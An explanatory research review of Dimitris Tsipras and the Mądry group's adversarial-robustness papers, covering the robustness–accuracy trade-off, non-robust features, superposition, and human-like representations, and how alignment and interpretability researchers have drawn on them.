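# How AI alignment researchers have used Dimitris Tsipras's work on adversarial robustness

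## Tsipras, the Mądry lab and the papers at issue

Dimitris Tsipras is a computer scientist best known for his research on adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has changed, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a machine-learning model gets them wrong. The usual target is an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into a fixed list of categories. For example, adding the right faint pattern to a photograph of a dog can make the classifier label it a crab with high confidence. Between 2017 and 2019, Tsipras and his colleagues in Aleksander Mądry's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) wrote several of the standard papers on why this happens and how to train classifiers that resist it.

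These papers are about classifying images. They have also been used by researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems pursue what people intend, and in interpretability, who study what goes on inside neural networks. These researchers took from the papers an explanation (models rely on patterns that are real but fragile), a finding (training against attacks makes a model's internal representation of its input look more like a human's) and a training method. The papers could be entirely right about image classifiers and still not support what alignment researchers concluded from them.

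### Career and main papers

Tsipras earned a diploma in electrical and computer engineering at NTUA, the technical university in Athens, before moving to MIT, according to *Dimitris Tsipras*, Facebook Research's 2020 profile of him as a research fellow. He finished his doctorate under Mądry in September 2021 with the thesis *Learning Through the Lens of Robustness*. He then did research at Stanford, where his co-authors included Percy Liang and Gregory Valiant. The bibliography dblp lists their 2022 paper on what transformers, the networks behind language models, can learn from examples in their input.

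By 2024 Tsipras was at OpenAI, which credits him as a core contributor to reasoning research for o1, a model it trained to reason at length before answering. He is not on the separate lists for safety research, safety testing or safety leadership, though Mądry is listed under safety leadership. The credits don't establish where Tsipras works in late 2026.

An online publication list, *Dimitris Tsipras*, counts at least 30 papers between 2015 and 2024, on subjects as far apart as auction-style game theory and the poisoning of training data. Alignment researchers mostly use four:

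- *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) treats robust training as a contest in which an attacker searches for the most damaging small change to each input and the model learns to withstand it. The search method is projected gradient descent (PGD).
- In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), the group argues that resistance to attack can cost a model accuracy on ordinary inputs, and constructs a case in which it must.
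- *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) reports that models can learn to classify ordinary photographs from images whose labels look wrong to people, which suggests that the fragile patterns carry real information.
- *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019) is about representations, the internal activations by which a network encodes an input, and how much closer they come to human perception after robust training.

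All four papers have several authors, and Tsipras, Shibani Santurkar and Logan Engstrom share first authorship on the 2018 paper. Credit for the results therefore belongs to the group, and only the thesis is by Tsipras alone.

### Measuring robustness

Whether a model is "robust" depends on which changes the attacker may make to its input. These changes form the perturbation set, which usually contains every change no larger than some limit ε. Under the most common measure of size, the ℓ∞ norm, the attacker may alter every pixel, but none by more than ε. The ℓ2 norm instead limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, so a large change to a few pixels can count as much as a small change to many. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) use both norms and note that the right perturbation set depends on the application. In other work, researchers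 including Tsipras and Engstrom have let the attacker rotate or shift the image instead.

A model's standard accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that it classifies correctly. Its robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under the worst perturbation from a given set. Robust accuracy cannot exceed standard accuracy, because the attacker can always leave an input unchanged. In practice, researchers estimate robust accuracy by running the strongest attack they have, so a published figure may be too high if a better attack exists.

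Ordinary training adjusts a model to lower its average error on the training data. Adversarial training lowers the worst error the attacker can cause on each input, averaged over the training data. At each step, the trainer searches for a damaging perturbation of each training input, then updates the model on the perturbed versions.

The gap between the two kinds of training is large. Tsipras and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories. Their ordinary network had a standard accuracy of 92.2%. Its robust accuracy, and both scores for networks that they trained adversarially, depended on the budget:

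| Largest change to any pixel, as a share of the full brightness range | Ordinary training, robust accuracy | Adversarial training, standard accuracy | Adversarial training, robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 1.0% | 89.6% | 69.9% |
| 4/255 | 0.1% | 86.5% | 57.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.0% | 79.6% | 41.9% |

At the largest budget, the adversarially trained network lost more than twelve points of standard accuracy and still misclassified more than half of the attacked inputs.

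The loss of standard accuracy was puzzling because a popular view held that adversarial training was the ultimate form of data augmentation, the practice of adding altered copies of training images so that a model learns which alterations to ignore. If so, it should have helped on ordinary images too. With small training sets it sometimes did, most clearly on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. But the benefit shrank as the group added data, and with enough data adversarial training lowered standard accuracy. Mixing unaltered images into the training batches did not eliminate the loss. At the 8/255 budget, it raised standard accuracy to 84.7% but lowered robust accuracy to 37.6%, which looks like a different point on the same trade-off.

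### The 2018 toy model

Tsipras and colleagues built an artificial classification problem simple enough to analyse completely, to show that such a trade-off need not come from a flaw in the training method.

There are two equally common classes, labelled +1 and −1. Each input is a list of d + 1 numbers. The first, x₁, is either +1 or −1 and matches the label with probability p, say 95%. Each of the other d numbers is mostly noise, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and a mean close to zero, which is +η for class +1 and −η for class −1.

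With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the sign of a single faint feature matches the label only about 51% of the time. Averaging all 10,000 shrinks the noise by a factor of 100 (the square root of 10,000), to a standard deviation of 0.01, while the lean toward the label stays at 0.03. The average is therefore centered three standard deviations on the correct side of zero, and its sign matches the label more than 99% of the time. This is more accurate than x₁, so a model trained only for standard accuracy does better by using the faint features.

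Suppose an attacker can change each number by up to 0.06, which is 2η. This is hard to see in any single number because the noise is of size 1. But the attacker can push all 10,000 numbers the same way, which moves their average from +0.03 to −0.03 for an input of class +1. The averaging classifier is then wrong more than 99% of the time. The attack can't change the sign of x₁, because that would take a shift of at least 1.

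The paper's distinction between robust and non-robust features comes from this toy problem. A non-robust feature, such as the average of the faint numbers, predicts the correct label on ordinary data, but an allowed perturbation can reverse it. A robust feature, such as x₁, still predicts the label under every allowed perturbation, though it can be imperfect. x₁ is wrong 5% of the time with or without an attack. On this definition, a non-robust feature is not a mistake or an accident of too little data. In the toy problem, it is the best evidence available as long as no one has tampered with it.

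The group's main theorem shows that no classifier can do well on both scores, even if it combines both kinds of evidence. If a classifier has a standard accuracy of at least 1 − δ, its robust accuracy against a budget of 2η or more is at most pδ/(1 − p). When p = 0.95, this limit is 19δ, so a classifier with 99% standard accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% can have at most 76%. As standard accuracy approaches 100%, robust accuracy falls to zero.

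The proof starts from ordinary data, where x₁ is wrong for 5% of inputs and conflicts with the faint features in those cases. A classifier that is right 99% of the time errs on only 1% of all inputs, so it can follow x₁ in at most a fifth of these conflicts. The attacker's shift creates conflicts in the 95% of inputs for which x₁ is correct. These have exactly the same statistics as the natural conflicts, so no classifier can tell them apart. Following x₁ is now the right choice, but the classifier still does so at most a fifth of the time, so it correctly classifies at most a fifth of that 95%, or 19% of all inputs. For the other 5%, x₁ and the faint features now both point to the wrong class.

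More data would not help, because the theorem covers every possible classifier, including one that knows the distribution perfectly. By contrast, *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018), which Tsipras also co-wrote, studies a setting where robustness needs many more examples, but a model trained on enough of them can be both robust and accurate.

The theorem depends on how the group set up the problem. If x₁ were always right, a classifier could use it alone and have perfect standard and robust accuracy. If the attacker were limited to changes of 0.01, the averaging classifier would keep about 98% robust accuracy and the conflict would nearly disappear. Tsipras and colleagues acknowledge that they in effect assumed a problem with no classifier that is both robust and highly accurate. Photographs may be different. People seem to classify them both robustly and accurately,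 and in common image collections, pictures from different categories are too far apart for an attacker with the usual budget to turn one into another, so no argument this simple rules out a classifier that does well on both measures.

The group has two answers about people. One is that humans score below machines on some benchmarks, perhaps because they ignore the brittle patterns that machines exploit. The other is that even where an accurate and robust classifier exists, today's training methods may produce models that lean on non-robust features, and such models will lose accuracy when robust training takes those features away. The second answer seems the better one to me<br>

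, though it is a claim about what training tends to find, whereas the theorem is about what the data allow.

A second theorem in the paper does concern training. With a slightly stronger faint signal (η of at least 0.04 when d is 10,000), ordinary training of a support vector machine, a standard kind of linear classifier, gives more than 99% standard accuracy and less than 1% robust accuracy. Adversarial training on the same data produces a classifier that ignores the faint features and scores 95% on both. The two classifiers use different features only because their training objectives differ.

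Tsipras and colleagues also looked for this pattern in real data, with linear classifiers that tell handwritten fives from sevens. Ordinary training put weight even on pixels that barely correlate with the digit. Adversarial training put none on pixels whose correlation fell below a cut-off set by the attacker's budget. On the training images, it lowered standard accuracy from 98.4% to 94.1% and raised robust accuracy from 13.7% to 76.1%. An ordinary classifier that saw only a few of the best-correlated pixels was more robust than the adversarially trained one. This is decent evidence that the mechanism operates outside the toy problem, but each feature here is a single pixel whose weight can be read directly, and the features of a deep network are much harder to identify.

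### The safety grant and the word "aligned"

The clearest link between Tsipras himself and AI safety is a grant from Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on catastrophic risks. Open Philanthropy recommended $330,792 over three years to Stanford for his early-career research on adversarial robustness "as a means to improve AI safety". Catherine Olsson was the grant investigator, and the grant was part of the funder's programme on potential risks from advanced AI. The quoted wording is the funder's, and the published description is too short to explain how robustness would reduce those risks.

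Little can be found on alignment under Tsipras's own name. In the abstract of his thesis, he asks how to build systems "robust and reliable enough for real-world deployment", and a Facebook Research profile of him gives the same aim in nearly the same words. This is a safety goal in the everyday engineering sense. In the abstract, he does not mention AI systems with goals of their own or the problem of getting them to pursue what people intend.

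It does contain the word "aligned", which can cause confusion. Tsipras writes there that the features robust models rely on are more aligned with human perception, and the 2018 paper calls some properties of robust models "human-aligned". Both phrases refer to vision. People don't react to tiny changes in pixels, and a robust model has learned not to either, so the two should respond to more of the same things in an image. The group called its early experiments on this exploratory.

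AI alignment is about what a system is trying to do. An AI agent could perceive a room as a person does and still pursue an aim that nobody gave it, and a classifier might do exactly the job its owner wanted using inhuman features. A result about human-aligned features can still matter for alignment, for instance if it helps people inspect a model's concepts or use them to specify goals, but the 2018 paper does not try to make that further argument.

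## Non-robust features and the dispute over what adversarial examples are

The 2018 toy problem showed how a classifier can become vulnerable by using good evidence, but the group had deliberately built that evidence into it. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) then argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that ordinary photographs also contain such evidence. Tsipras is one of the paper's four equal first authors.

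Their definitions cover a problem with two classes, labelled +1 and −1. A feature is any function f that turns an input x into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. With y for the correct label and E for the average over the data:

- A feature is **ρ-useful** if E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ above zero. It tends to be positive for one class and negative for the other.
- A useful feature is **γ-robustly useful** if E[min y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ for some γ above zero, where the minimum runs over every change δ that the attacker may make to x. It still leans the right way on average after the worst allowed change to each input.
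- A **useful, non-robust feature** is ρ-useful but not γ-robustly useful for any γ ≥ 0.

In the 2018 toy problem, for example, the attack changes the usefulness of the average of the faint numbers from about 0.95 to about −0.95. It reduces the usefulness of the reliable first number only from 0.90 to 0.84.

### The relabelling experiment

Nobody can list the features in a photograph, so Ilyas and colleagues tested for non-robust ones indirectly:

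1. Train an ordinary classifier on ordinary photographs.
2. Pick a target class for each training image, either at random or by a fixed rule (every dog gets the target "cat", say).
3. Search for a small perturbation that makes the classifier assign the image to its target class.
4. Label the perturbed image as the target class. To a person, it is now a picture of a dog with the wrong label.
5. Train a new classifier on these images alone, and test it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

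They did this with CIFAR-10 and with Restricted ImageNet, a set of larger photographs in broad categories:

| Training data | Accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy on unaltered Restricted ImageNet images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The fixed-target images would teach a person to call dogs cats, but the new classifier often labels dogs correctly. If the perturbations had only exploited quirks of the first classifier, the second would have learned those quirks and failed on real photographs. So the perturbations must carry information that also helps to classify them.

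The fixed-target version is the stronger test, even though its scores are lower. Suppose a robust feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the attacker can shift it by 0.1. With random targets, the feature starts out unrelated to the new labels, and the attack shifts it 0.1 towards them. A classifier could learn from this weak but correct signal without using any non-robust feature. With fixed targets, every dog labelled "cat" has a value of about −0.9, so a classifier that relied on the robust feature would learn to link dog-like values with cats and would fail on real photographs. The 43.7% was therefore achieved even though what a person can see in the training images contradicted their labels.

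The same idea would explain why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another, because both would have learned the same non-robust features. To check this, the group trained five network designs on fixed-target images made with a single network. The original network's adversarial examples more often fooled the designs that learned more from those images.

In a companion experiment, they tried to remove the non-robust features from the training data. For each training image, they altered an unrelated image until an adversarially trained network represented the two alike, then gave the altered image the training image's label. A classifier trained on these altered images in the ordinary way had considerable robustness. When they used an ordinary network's representations instead, the new classifier was accurate but almost completely vulnerable. This suggests that vulnerability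 depends on the data as well as the training method.

### Objections and replies

In August 2019 the online journal Distill published a set of comments on the paper. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) answered each one in *Discussion and Author Responses*.

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured how much of the random-target result the faint correct signal could explain. Goh trained a linear classifier on the random-target images, using only ten features that are provably robust to small changes, and it scored 23.5% on real CIFAR-10 photographs. Goh compares this with a total of 88%, but that appears to be the Restricted ImageNet figure. The CIFAR-10 total is 63.3%, so the leak is more than a third of the score, though guessing accounts for 10 points of both numbers. The 23.5% is also only a lower bound, because a more complex classifier might extract more. The same method scored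 6.81% with fixed targets, which is worse than guessing. Goh concluded that the fixed-target result stands, and Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had designed that version with this leak in mind.

Eric Wallace suggested that the new classifier might just be copying the old one. This kind of copying works even with ordinary mistakes. A model trained only on handwritten digits that another model misread, with the misreadings as labels, still learns to read some digits correctly. Engstrom and colleagues accept the description. But the experiment also works when the two networks have different designs, so the second must be copying the first one's features rather than its weights. Those features could help it classify real photographs only if they were informative about them.

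The comment most damaging to the claim in the paper's title was Nakkiran's (2019) *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. Nakkiran searched for perturbations that push one network towards the target class while keeping ten similar networks on the correct class. With changes of up to 8/255 per pixel, these fooled the intended network 98.6% of the time but a freshly trained one only 0.8% of the time. Perturbations from PGD, the standard search method, fooled the freshly trained network 52.1% of the time. When Nakkiran repeated the fixed-target experiment with the non-transferring perturbations, the new classifier got only 2.5% of real photographs right, because it had learned to match the visible content to the shifted labels.

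Nakkiran also built a problem in which the data have no fragile patterns and the vulnerability comes from overfitting. The images are all black or all white with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple classifier can separate them even under very large perturbations. A network trained until it memorised the wrong labels changed its answer on almost every test image after a change of 0.01 per pixel, while one trained for a single pass through the data was robust.

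Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from features, and a footnote in the original paper makes the same point. Their thesis is that "adversarial examples will not just go away as we fix bugs in our models". This claim is weaker than the one in the paper's title, and the fixed-target experiment supports it.

They also say that models trained on the fixed-target images favour non-robust features over robust ones, but in Nakkiran's own runs with PGD this preference seems to depend on the attack. Under a limit on the total size of the change, the new classifier matched the true labels more often than the shifted ones (33.2% against 27.3%). Under the per-pixel limit, it matched the shifted labels more often (40.4% against 23.7%).

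The formal definition withstood criticism less well than the experiment. Nakkiran calls it vacuous because every dataset has non-robust features under it. Any robust feature can be made into one by adding something that is constant on real data but that an attacker can change. Ilyas and colleagues concede that their definition admits such hybrids, but point out that hybrids can't explain the fixed-target result, since the attack would flip only the useless part and a model would still learn to associate the useful part with the wrong label. That seems right, but it means the concept rests more on the experiment than on the mathematics.

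Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer objected to the paper's scope. They argued that robustness researchers already knew that models rely on superficial patterns, and that tiny perturbations are a small part of the problem. A network can reach 50% accuracy on ImageNet from fine detail alone, in images that look uniformly grey to a person. Adversarial training can even make a network less robust to other changes, as when it cut one network's accuracy on foggy images from 85.7% to 55.3%. Engstrom and colleagues agreed that robustness should cover much more than tiny perturbations, and saw other kinds of useful but incomprehensible features as further support for their thesis. But the fog result shows that a feature that survives one set of perturbations may still fail under another.

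In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) questioned how generally useful non-robust features are. Using the companion experiment's method, they made one set of images with mainly robust features and another with mainly non-robust ones. They then trained networks on each set with labels and in three ways that need no labels: matching altered copies of the same image, filling in hidden patches, and removing added noise. To score a network, they trained a simple classifier on its representations and divided the classifier's accuracy by the accuracy the same method achieves on the original images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest score across the training methods was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust features. Adversarial examples also transferred well between network designs but poorly between training methods.

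Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts for a particular training method and not "real" features. They are still useful by the 2019 definition, which requires only that a feature correlate with the label, but the result undercuts the stronger idea that any good learner of images would pick them up. Li and colleagues also retested the robustness gained by training on "robust" images. Under a stronger set of attacks, with changes of up to 4/255 per pixel, one such classifier kept an accuracy of only about 12%, so the companion experiment looks weaker than it did in 2019.

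### How alignment researchers read the result

Rohin Shah covered the paper and the Distill comments in issue 62 of the Alignment Newsletter, a research digest for people working on AI safety. Shah wrote "I buy this hypothesis," reasoning that it explains both why adversarial examples occur (the features reduce a model's training error) and why they transfer. Alex Turner's AI alignment reading group at Oregon State University also discussed the paper, and the group's announcement linked to the newsletter for summaries and counterpoints.

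Shah was more confident in the claim than the people who had made it. Nakkiran's black and white squares require a network to memorise wrong labels, and Shah expected this sort of overfitting to fade with large and varied datasets. Shah thought adversarial examples persist anyway because models use different features from people. Shah also agreed strongly with Hendrycks and Gilmer, and proposed the term "fragile correlation" for a pattern that holds on test data from the same source but breaks when conditions change. This is arguably the more useful idea for alignment, where researchers usually worry about how a system will behave in new situations rather than about someone altering the pixels in its input.

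In 2023 the interpretability researcher Stephen Casper weighed seven pieces of evidence for and against the view that adversarial examples are features. He found three inconclusive: the link between robustness and interpretability, the transfer of adversarial examples, and the loss of accuracy from adversarial training. He counted the relabelling experiment as strong evidence for the view. He took Nakkiran's perturbations as mild support, because they show that real bugs exist but turn up only when someone searches for them specifically. He saw weak support in theoretical work that finds useful but uninterpretable features in the data without training any particular network. He considered superposition moderate evidence for the view, which readers disputed.

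Casper's one-line summary of adversarial examples is "Definitively, they are features", but he writes beneath it that we are probably somewhere in between, though mostly in a world of features. The milder version fits the exhibits better, because only one of the seven is strong and Nakkiran's perturbations rule out "definitively" if it means "always".

Casper concluded from this that people may never fully understand a non-robust network in intuitive terms if it relies on useful features that mean nothing to them. He therefore favoured building networks that are robust and interpretable from the start over reverse-engineering ordinary ones. Ilyas and colleagues had made a similar claim in 2019, that no explanation of a model can be both faithful and meaningful to humans while the model relies on non-robust features.

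Part of this follows for image classifiers. An explanation that mentions only ears and tails will leave out the features that let the fixed-target classifier reach 43.7% accuracy. How much it would leave out for an ordinary classifier is unclear, because the experiment shows what non-robust features can do alone, not how much a network relies on them when ears and tails are also available. People can also describe things they can't see, as physicists do, and Casper allows that a full explanation might exist in unintuitive terms. Casper limited the evidence to vision, and the 2023 results give a reason to keep that limit. Language models get most of their training by predicting text, without human labels, and non-robust features did badly under the label-free methods that Li and colleagues tried.

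### Superposition as a rival account

Superposition is a different explanation for adversarial examples. A network layer with n dimensions can hold at most n features at right angles to each other. If it stores more, their directions overlap, and activating one feature slightly activates others. The overlap does little harm on ordinary inputs, because few features are active at once and the network can learn to ignore small spurious activations. But an attacker can activate many features at once. If a hundred features each overlap a target feature by 0.1, raising each of them by 0.1 raises the target by a full unit. The attack on the faint numbers in the 2018 toy problem also adds up many small changes, but the changes here exploit the way the network stores information and need not carry any evidence about the correct class.

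Researchers at the AI company Anthropic proposed this link in 2022. They trained small networks to compress many features into a narrow layer and reconstruct them, and found that networks with more features per dimension were easier to attack.

Casper objected that the result was only a correlation, and that a network with more features might be easier to attack because the attacker has more features to work with. Casper also thought the measure of features per dimension looked unsound. It adds up the squared weights and divides by the number of dimensions, but in many networks one can scale up all the weights without changing any classification. A commenter replied that Anthropic's toy networks use the same weights to compress and to reconstruct, so rescaling them changes the output and the measure is meaningful there. Casper accepted the correction.

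Casper's main objection was that superposition should make deep, narrow networks more vulnerable than shallow, wide ones, but an experiment had found the opposite. Xander Davies saw no reason to expect narrow networks to be more vulnerable if both kinds have the same number of neurons and learn the same features. Casper answered that a narrow layer has to carry more information per neuron. Davies also thought that Casper's evidence supported the opposite conclusion, because superposition would explain how adversarial examples can be very common, even in large models, and still be bugs.

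Later experiments tested whether superposition causes adversarial vulnerability. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) trained toy networks to pass 100 features through 20 dimensions. They controlled superposition by changing how often each feature was active, since rarer features are easier to pack together. More superposition generally made the networks more vulnerable, apart from a dip at the point where features settle into opposite pairs. Conversely, adversarial training on the same kind of data reduced the number of features per dimension, and in one comparison the ordinary network had about twice as much interference between features as the robust one.

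In ResNet18, a standard image network, Gorton and Lewis could vary robustness but not superposition, because nobody has a way to control superposition in a real network. They took versions adversarially trained with different budgets and fitted sparse autoencoders to them, tools that try to break a network's activations into many features with only a few active at a time. The fit was better for the more robust versions, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. They could think of no other explanation, but the 2019 account also predicts a better fit, because a network that has stopped using non-robust features has fewer features to store. Their finding that PGD attacks activate 2.8 times as many features in the last stage of the network is closer to something only superposition would predict.

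In *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), Stevinson and colleagues calculated the most damaging perturbation to a toy classifier from the way it arranges its features, and PGD found nearly the same one. Attacks also transferred better between separately trained networks when correlations in the data led both networks to arrange their features similarly. A 2026 replication reproduced these results, though some magnitudes differed, partly because the released code left out the repeated random starts described in the paper.

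The replication's figures also help address Casper's worry about the number of features. A network with five features in five dimensions had a robust accuracy of 97.3%, while one with four features in two dimensions had 79.5%. The second network was more vulnerable even though it had fewer features for an attacker to use, so crowding itself seems to matter, at least in toy networks.

The two accounts are compatible, despite the titles. One is about which patterns in the data predict the label, while the other is about how a network stores what it has learned, and a network could well store non-robust features in superposition. Adversarial examples can also occur without superposition. The averaging classifier in the 2018 toy problem computes a single number, so it has nothing to superpose, but it still fails under attack.

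The relabelling experiment is the hardest result to explain by superposition alone. Gorton and Lewis suggest that perturbations encode interfering combinations of useful circuits, which would let a new network learn from them. They state this in one line of a table and do not test it. This explanation probably requires the new network to arrange its features much as the old one did. Running the fixed-target experiment on toy networks with and without superposition would directly test the explanation.

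The answer matters for Casper's conclusion. If most adversarial examples come from interference, people might be able to understand the underlying features once they are separated, and work on robustness would also make networks easier to interpret, as Gorton and Lewis hope. If they come mostly from non-robust features in the data, some features would mean nothing to a person even when fully separated.

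## Whether robust training gives models human-like concepts

Casper wanted networks that are interpretable from the start, and adversarial training is one possible way to produce them. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) treat it as a way to choose which features a network learns. They argue that making a network ignore small pixel changes, as people do, pushes it towards the features people use. Convolutional layers are a precedent, since researchers introduced them so that a network would respond to a pattern in the same way wherever it appears in the picture.

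This argument is incomplete, because robust training makes a network ignore small changes that people ignore, but doesn't directly stop it from ignoring differences that people notice. In principle, a robust classifier could treat a dog and a patch of coloured static as the same thing, as long as small changes to either one didn't affect its answer. Researchers have to test by experiment whether robust training also removes these blind spots.

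### The 2019 experiments

The group compared ordinary and adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50, a common network design, on full ImageNet (1,000 categories) and on the nine animal categories of Restricted ImageNet. The attacker could change each image by an ℓ2 distance of at most 3.

| Network | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet, ordinary training | 98.0% | 4.7% |
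| Restricted ImageNet, adversarial training | 92.4% | 81.9% |
| ImageNet, ordinary training | 76.1% | 0.1% |
| ImageNet, adversarial training | 57.9% | 35.2% |

Write R(x) for a network's representation of an image x, meaning the activations of its next-to-last layer. The main experiment takes two photographs, x₁ and x₂, and searches for a change δ to the first that makes its representation match that of the second:

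x₁′ = x₁ + arg min_δ ‖R(x₁ + δ) − R(x₂)‖₂

An ordinary network represents x₁′ almost exactly as it represents x₂, yet x₁′ tends to look almost exactly like x₁. With a robust network, x₁′ resembles x₂ in its main features. This happens whether x₁ is any of several photographs or pure noise, and even when x₂ belongs to a category that was missing from the training data.

Some of this follows from the training itself, since a tiny δ can't move a robust network's representation very far. To test whether the effect held for larger changes, the group capped the size of δ and measured how close the two representations could get. For the robust network, they stayed well apart until the cap was much larger than the one used in training, so the effect extends far beyond the small changes that training covered.

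In a second experiment, the group searched for the image that most strongly activates a single unit of the representation. Ordinary networks produced patterns that mean little to a person, while robust networks produced recognisable ones. In robust networks, a given unit produced the same pattern from different starting images, and the test photographs that activated the unit most also contained that pattern. The group could also add stripes or red limbs to an existing photograph by stopping the search early.

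Researchers who visualise ordinary networks usually add regularisation, which steers the search towards natural-looking pictures. This makes it hard to tell whether a pattern comes from the network or from the regularisation. The robust networks could be visualised without regularisation.

The main weakness of this evidence is that nearly all of it consists of pictures that the group interpreted itself. The group picked many of the images and units at random, which limits cherry-picking, but it didn't ask anyone else to name what they saw. A resemblance is also easier to find when the target image is printed alongside.

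### Tests on people

*Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc, Mądry and colleagues, 2023) turned the matching experiment into a controlled test. The researchers started from white noise and adjusted it until a network's activations at some stage matched those for a natural image. They call the result a model metamer, and the network treats it as equivalent to the original image from that stage onwards. People then sorted the metamers into 16 categories. For ten ordinary vision networks, people's accuracy fell to near chance on metamers from the latest stages, so these networks miss many differences that people can see.

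Adversarial training made the metamers easier to recognise in all five robust vision networks. Training on random changes of the same size did not, so the benefit seems to come from searching for the worst change and not just from exposure to noise. But late-stage metamers were still not fully recognisable for any network, and Feather and colleagues note that a 16-way choice overstates how recognisable they are, because people can score above chance on badly distorted images.

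They also tested each network's metamers on the other networks. Late-stage metamers from an ordinary ResNet-50 were mostly unrecognisable to the others too, while those from robust versions were more recognisable. This suggests a modest explanation for the 2019 pictures. Robust training may remove some of a network's idiosyncrasies, which would make it more like both people and other networks.

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, tested whether the image changes that fool a robust network also affect people. They used PGD attacks on ordinary and robust ResNet-50s to perturb the images. They recruited 119 people online, showed them each image for 200 milliseconds and asked them to pick one of nine animal categories.

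At an ℓ2 budget of 30, perturbations from a robust network trained at a budget of 3 changed what people saw about 90% of the time. When the perturbations targeted a particular category, people chose that category 60% of the time, against about 11% by chance. Perturbations of the same size from an ordinary network had almost no effect, and neither did blending in a photograph of the target category. Gaziv and colleagues estimate that people also tolerate random noise up to an ℓ2 length of 30. So the direction of a change matters much more than its size, and researchers can use a robust network to find directions that affect what people see.

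They describe these as "wormholes" between categories, close to every image but hidden until now. This description may make the human errors sound stranger than they are. A budget of 30 is ten times the training budget and nearly a quarter of the typical distance between two ImageNet photographs (about 130). Spread evenly, a change of that size would shift every colour value by about 8% of its range, and an attacker can concentrate it where it is most visible. Someone who answers "frog" may be correctly reporting frog-like shapes that the attack has added to the picture. The results are still good evidence that robust networks use some of the same visual features as people, but weaker evidence that adversarial examples can fool people too.

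The match also has limits. To be misled as often as a second robust network, people needed a change about twice as large. More robustness also doesn't simply mean more similarity to people. A network trained at a budget of 1 was a worse guide to human perception than the one trained at 3, and one trained at 10 produced less disruption for a given size of change.

### Whether human-like models are more robust

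If human-like features indicated robustness, people could check a model's robustness by looking at its features, but the evidence that they do is poor. Across 26 vision networks, Feather and colleagues found a correlation of 0.73 between robustness and how recognisable a network's metamers are, though most of it came from the difference between adversarially trained networks and the rest. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant.

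They also compared two networks that seemed equally robust and found that one had much more recognisable metamers. The other network belongs to the VOne family, whose first stage is modelled on the visual cortex. Researchers in a later study could not run their standard attacks on VOne networks and suspected that earlier work had overestimated the networks' robustness, so this comparison is weaker evidence.

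That later study is by Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025), in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*. "Alignment" here means similarity to biological vision. They scored 118 vision models on 106 benchmarks, then attacked them with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, at budgets of 0.25/255, 0.5/255 and 1/255 per pixel. The average scores predicted robust accuracy only weakly:

- Similarity to recordings from primate brains explained at most 13% of the variation between models.
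- Similarity to human behaviour explained 7.1% at the smallest budget and had no significant relationship at the other two.
- Performance on engineering tasks, such as recognising distorted images, explained up to 27% at the two smaller budgets and had no significant relationship at the largest.

Some individual benchmarks did much better, mainly ones about texture and shape. Hoak and colleagues summarise this as a preference for texture, which is confusing because several of these benchmarks give higher scores to models that classify by shape when shape and texture conflict. On those benchmarks, more robust models relied more on shape, as people do.

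The study doesn't contradict the metamer experiments, because it compares ready-made models that differ in many ways and so can't isolate the effect of adversarial training on a network. Hoak and colleagues also used attack budgets far below the usual 8/255, so that the models' accuracies would differ instead of all falling to zero. But the study is evidence against the broad idea that any step towards human-like vision will make a model more secure.

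In 2024 the researcher Stanislav Fort argued that adversarial examples in vision are a small version of the alignment problem. People can recognise a tortoise but can't write down how, so they teach a machine with labelled examples. The machine then classifies new photographs, and even noisy ones, as people would. But images have so many dimensions that the ones it classifies differently can be too rare to meet by chance and still lie close to almost every image, where an attacker who searches will find them. Fort expects the same problem with human values, which people also have to convey indirectly, and thinks alignment researchers should solve the easier vision problem on the way to solving alignment.

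The analogy between adversarial robustness and alignment holds up well for testing, because a model can agree with people on average and still differ from them badly in the worst case. It is weaker in other ways, since people nearly always agree on whether a picture shows a tortoise but disagree about values, and an AI system with the wrong aims could do harm without an attacker.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, tried to make a vision model robust without adversarial training. Their network receives each image at four resolutions, with noise and jitter inspired by eye movements. It combines predictions from several layers using a rule that stops any one layer from dominating. At a budget of 8/255, they reported robust accuracies of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 categories. Attacks on the network also produced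 changes that people could recognise. This fitted their "Interpretability-Robustness Hypothesis", that a model will be robust if attacks on it typically look meaningful to people.

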